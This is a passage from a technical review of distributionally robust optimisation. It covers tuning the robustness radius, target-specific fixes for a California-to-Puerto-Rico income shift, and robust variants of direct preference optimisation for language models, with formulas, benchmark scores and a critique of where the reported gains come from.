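The open-source library *dro* now makes such checks easier. It combines 14 kinds of robust objective with nine kinds of model, for 79 methods in all (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *DRO*). Some of the objectives let the adversary change only the inputs, or only the labels given the inputs. For linear models, the library can also compute the worst-case distribution after training, which a developer can compare with what is known about the target. On 10,000 examples, it cuts the time for one Kullback-Leibler fit from 32 seconds to about 2. This makes it practical to try many radii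 but doesn't show which one is right.

### Choosing the radius with and without target data

Duchi and Namkoong tested choosing the radius with a small sample from a population harder than the training one, but not from the target. In their simulation, the relation between inputs and outcomes varied along a scale from 0 to 1, and values near 0 were rare in the training data. They trained on 1,000 examples and chose the divergence and radius that gave the lowest error on 100 extra examples from the middle of the scale. The chosen model did well at 0, which never occurred in training, and lost little performance on average. Their other rule, which uses the worst of five slices of the training data sorted by outcome, was somewhat too cautious in the same test.

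The simulation favors this approach because the extra sample is shifted in the same direction as the target, only less far. Real shifts don't come arranged along a single direction like this. On the income task, Liu and colleagues compared three criteria for choosing settings with source data alone: average accuracy, the smallest difference between subgroups, and accuracy in the worst subgroup. All three gave similar results in Puerto Rico. Robust methods improved markedly when they instead chose settings by accuracy on validation data from Puerto Rico.

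Tree-based models also improved substantially, so part of the benefit comes from using target data and doesn't depend on the adversary. Robust methods may gain more than most because their results depend heavily on their settings. The good results no longer come from protection against an unknown shift, since the developer has already seen labelled examples of it.

Such examples can also be added to the training set. Liu and colleagues looked for the kinds of people for whom the predictions of models trained on data from California and from Puerto Rico differed most, and found mainly college graduates in management, business and education. Adding 250 labelled examples of these people from Puerto Rico raised accuracy there more than adding 250 random ones.

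The occupations also suggested that missing data on language was a cause of the loss, since these jobs depend on communication and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. After Liu and colleagues added proficiency in English from the original census survey, the loss of accuracy shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points for XGBoost, and target accuracy improved for all 22 methods. The new column turned much of a conditional shift into a covariate shift. California has many residents who speak little English, so a model given this attribute can learn how it relates to income. Without the column, an adversary could in principle have given these people more weight, but it could not distinguish them from others with high losses.

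The remedy was specific to the target, since the same column made no significant difference when the model moved from California to South Dakota. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) also tailors its remedy to the target, by adapting models that use a language model to help represent table rows. It compares these models with five robust methods and, citing earlier work, describes robust training as ineffective against real shifts in tabular data.

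### Preference training of language models

Researchers have also used the joint ball when adjusting language models to human preferences, a setting where the final result isn't measured by counting errors. Developers commonly make this adjustment after a model's main training. People, or a model that imitates their judgements, compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more likely. The users of the finished model may have different preferences from the people who made the comparisons.

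Direct preference optimisation (DPO) treats this as classification. For a prompt $s$ with preferred response $a$ and rejected response $b$, let

$$h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(b\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid s)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ those of the model it started from. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-\beta h})$, which is the logistic loss with margin $\beta h$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point.

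In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) minimise the largest expected value of this loss over a Kullback-Leibler ball around the joint distribution of prompts, responses and preference labels. In practice, they fix the temperature $\tau$ of the Kullback-Leibler weights instead of the ball's radius. They also propose a version with a Wasserstein ball.

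In their first test, they trained GPT-2, a small language model, on preference comparisons from a reward that mostly favoured expressing fear and slightly favoured expressing anger, then gradually shifted the evaluation reward towards anger. The ordinary model did best near the training mixture and got much worse as the mixture changed, while both robust models stayed stable. In a second test, they trained a model with about a billion parameters on pairs of objectives from a reward model, such as truthfulness and complexity. The robust versions scored higher than ordinary DPO on all five evaluation objectives, three of which were not used in training.

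The third test used standard benchmarks. The table lists percentage scores for ordinary DPO, then for the Kullback-Leibler version at the temperature shown. Scores hardly differed on the other two benchmarks.

| Model size and temperature | Following instructions | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, τ = 0.05 | 48 / 56 | 8 / 8 | 35 / 32 | 17 / 18 |
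| 3 billion, τ = 0.005 | 55 / 74 | 8 / 19 | 36 / 35 | 30 / 32 |
| 8 billion, τ = 0.01 | 62 / 75 | 3 / 22 | 44 / 36 | 33 / 37 |

The gains in following instructions and in mathematics are large, although the 8-billion-parameter model lost 8 points in multistep reasoning. These gains are hard to attribute to protection against a change in preferences, because a mathematics test is not a reweighting of preference data. The comparison also omits the models' scores before preference training, so it is possible that ordinary DPO damaged abilities the models already had and the robust version damaged them less.

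### Whether the result about mistakes applies here

Theorem 3 covers the training objective of robust DPO, because the loss is logistic and the adversary can weight each comparison separately. The earlier conclusions about predicted labels would also apply if the evaluation counted how often the model ranks the preferred response in a pair higher.

Rewards and benchmark scores depend on the responses the model writes, and therefore on the size of $h$ as well as its sign. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer response A to response B, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the starting model writes B a thousand times as often as A. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, ordinary DPO multiplies the odds of A against B by about 4,800, so the trained model writes A almost five times as often as B. Robust DPO at $\tau=1$ multiplies the odds by only 69, so the model still writes B about 14 times as often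 as A. Both methods raise the odds of A, as the 0-1 theory predicts, but users would get very different responses.

So reward could still improve despite the collapse. The minimax guarantee does not ensure this, because it limits the preference loss under a changed distribution, and a low preference loss need not mean a high reward.

The same calculation suggests a simpler explanation for the gains, which is that strong weighting keeps the model near its starting point. Under ideal conditions, the best margin at temperature $\tau$ is $\tau/(1+\tau)$ times the log-odds of the preference, as it was for emails. Since the margin is $\beta h$, robust DPO gives exactly the model that ordinary DPO would give with $\beta$ multiplied by $1+1/\tau$. The factor is 2 at $\tau=1$, 21 at $\tau=0.05$ and 201 at $\tau=0.005$. Two passes over a limited data set will not reach this ideal, but the effect is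 in the same direction. Staying near the starting point helps when the new users want the opposite of the preferences in the training data, and would also preserve earlier abilities. Ordinary DPO with a larger $\beta$ would test this explanation. In a related check, Xu and colleagues stopped ordinary DPO on the smallest model after two, four or six passes, and the scores barely changed.

*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) replaces the classification loss with a squared-error regression. The model writes two responses, a reward function scores both, and training fits the change in their relative probability to the difference in reward. An adversary reweights or shifts the data within a Kullback-Leibler, Pearson or Wasserstein ball. Sahu and Wells report better results than earlier robust and ordinary methods on both of Xu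 and colleagues' controlled tests and on a data set about helpful and harmless answers.

Xu and colleagues had proved that the error in the parameters of robust DPO shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ comparisons. The rate for ordinary DPO is $n^{-1/2}$. Sahu and Wells prove that the robust versions also achieve this faster rate, under standard assumptions about the model and the data, so the slower rate was a limitation of the earlier proof rather than of the method.

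Their method is a regression, so the theorems about classification don't apply to it, but the model class still matters. The reward function gives each response a definite score, so a flexible enough model could match every difference in reward, and the adversary could not then raise the loss by reweighting the data. Any advantage of the reweighting versions must therefore come from differences that the model cannot fit, or has not fitted when training stops.
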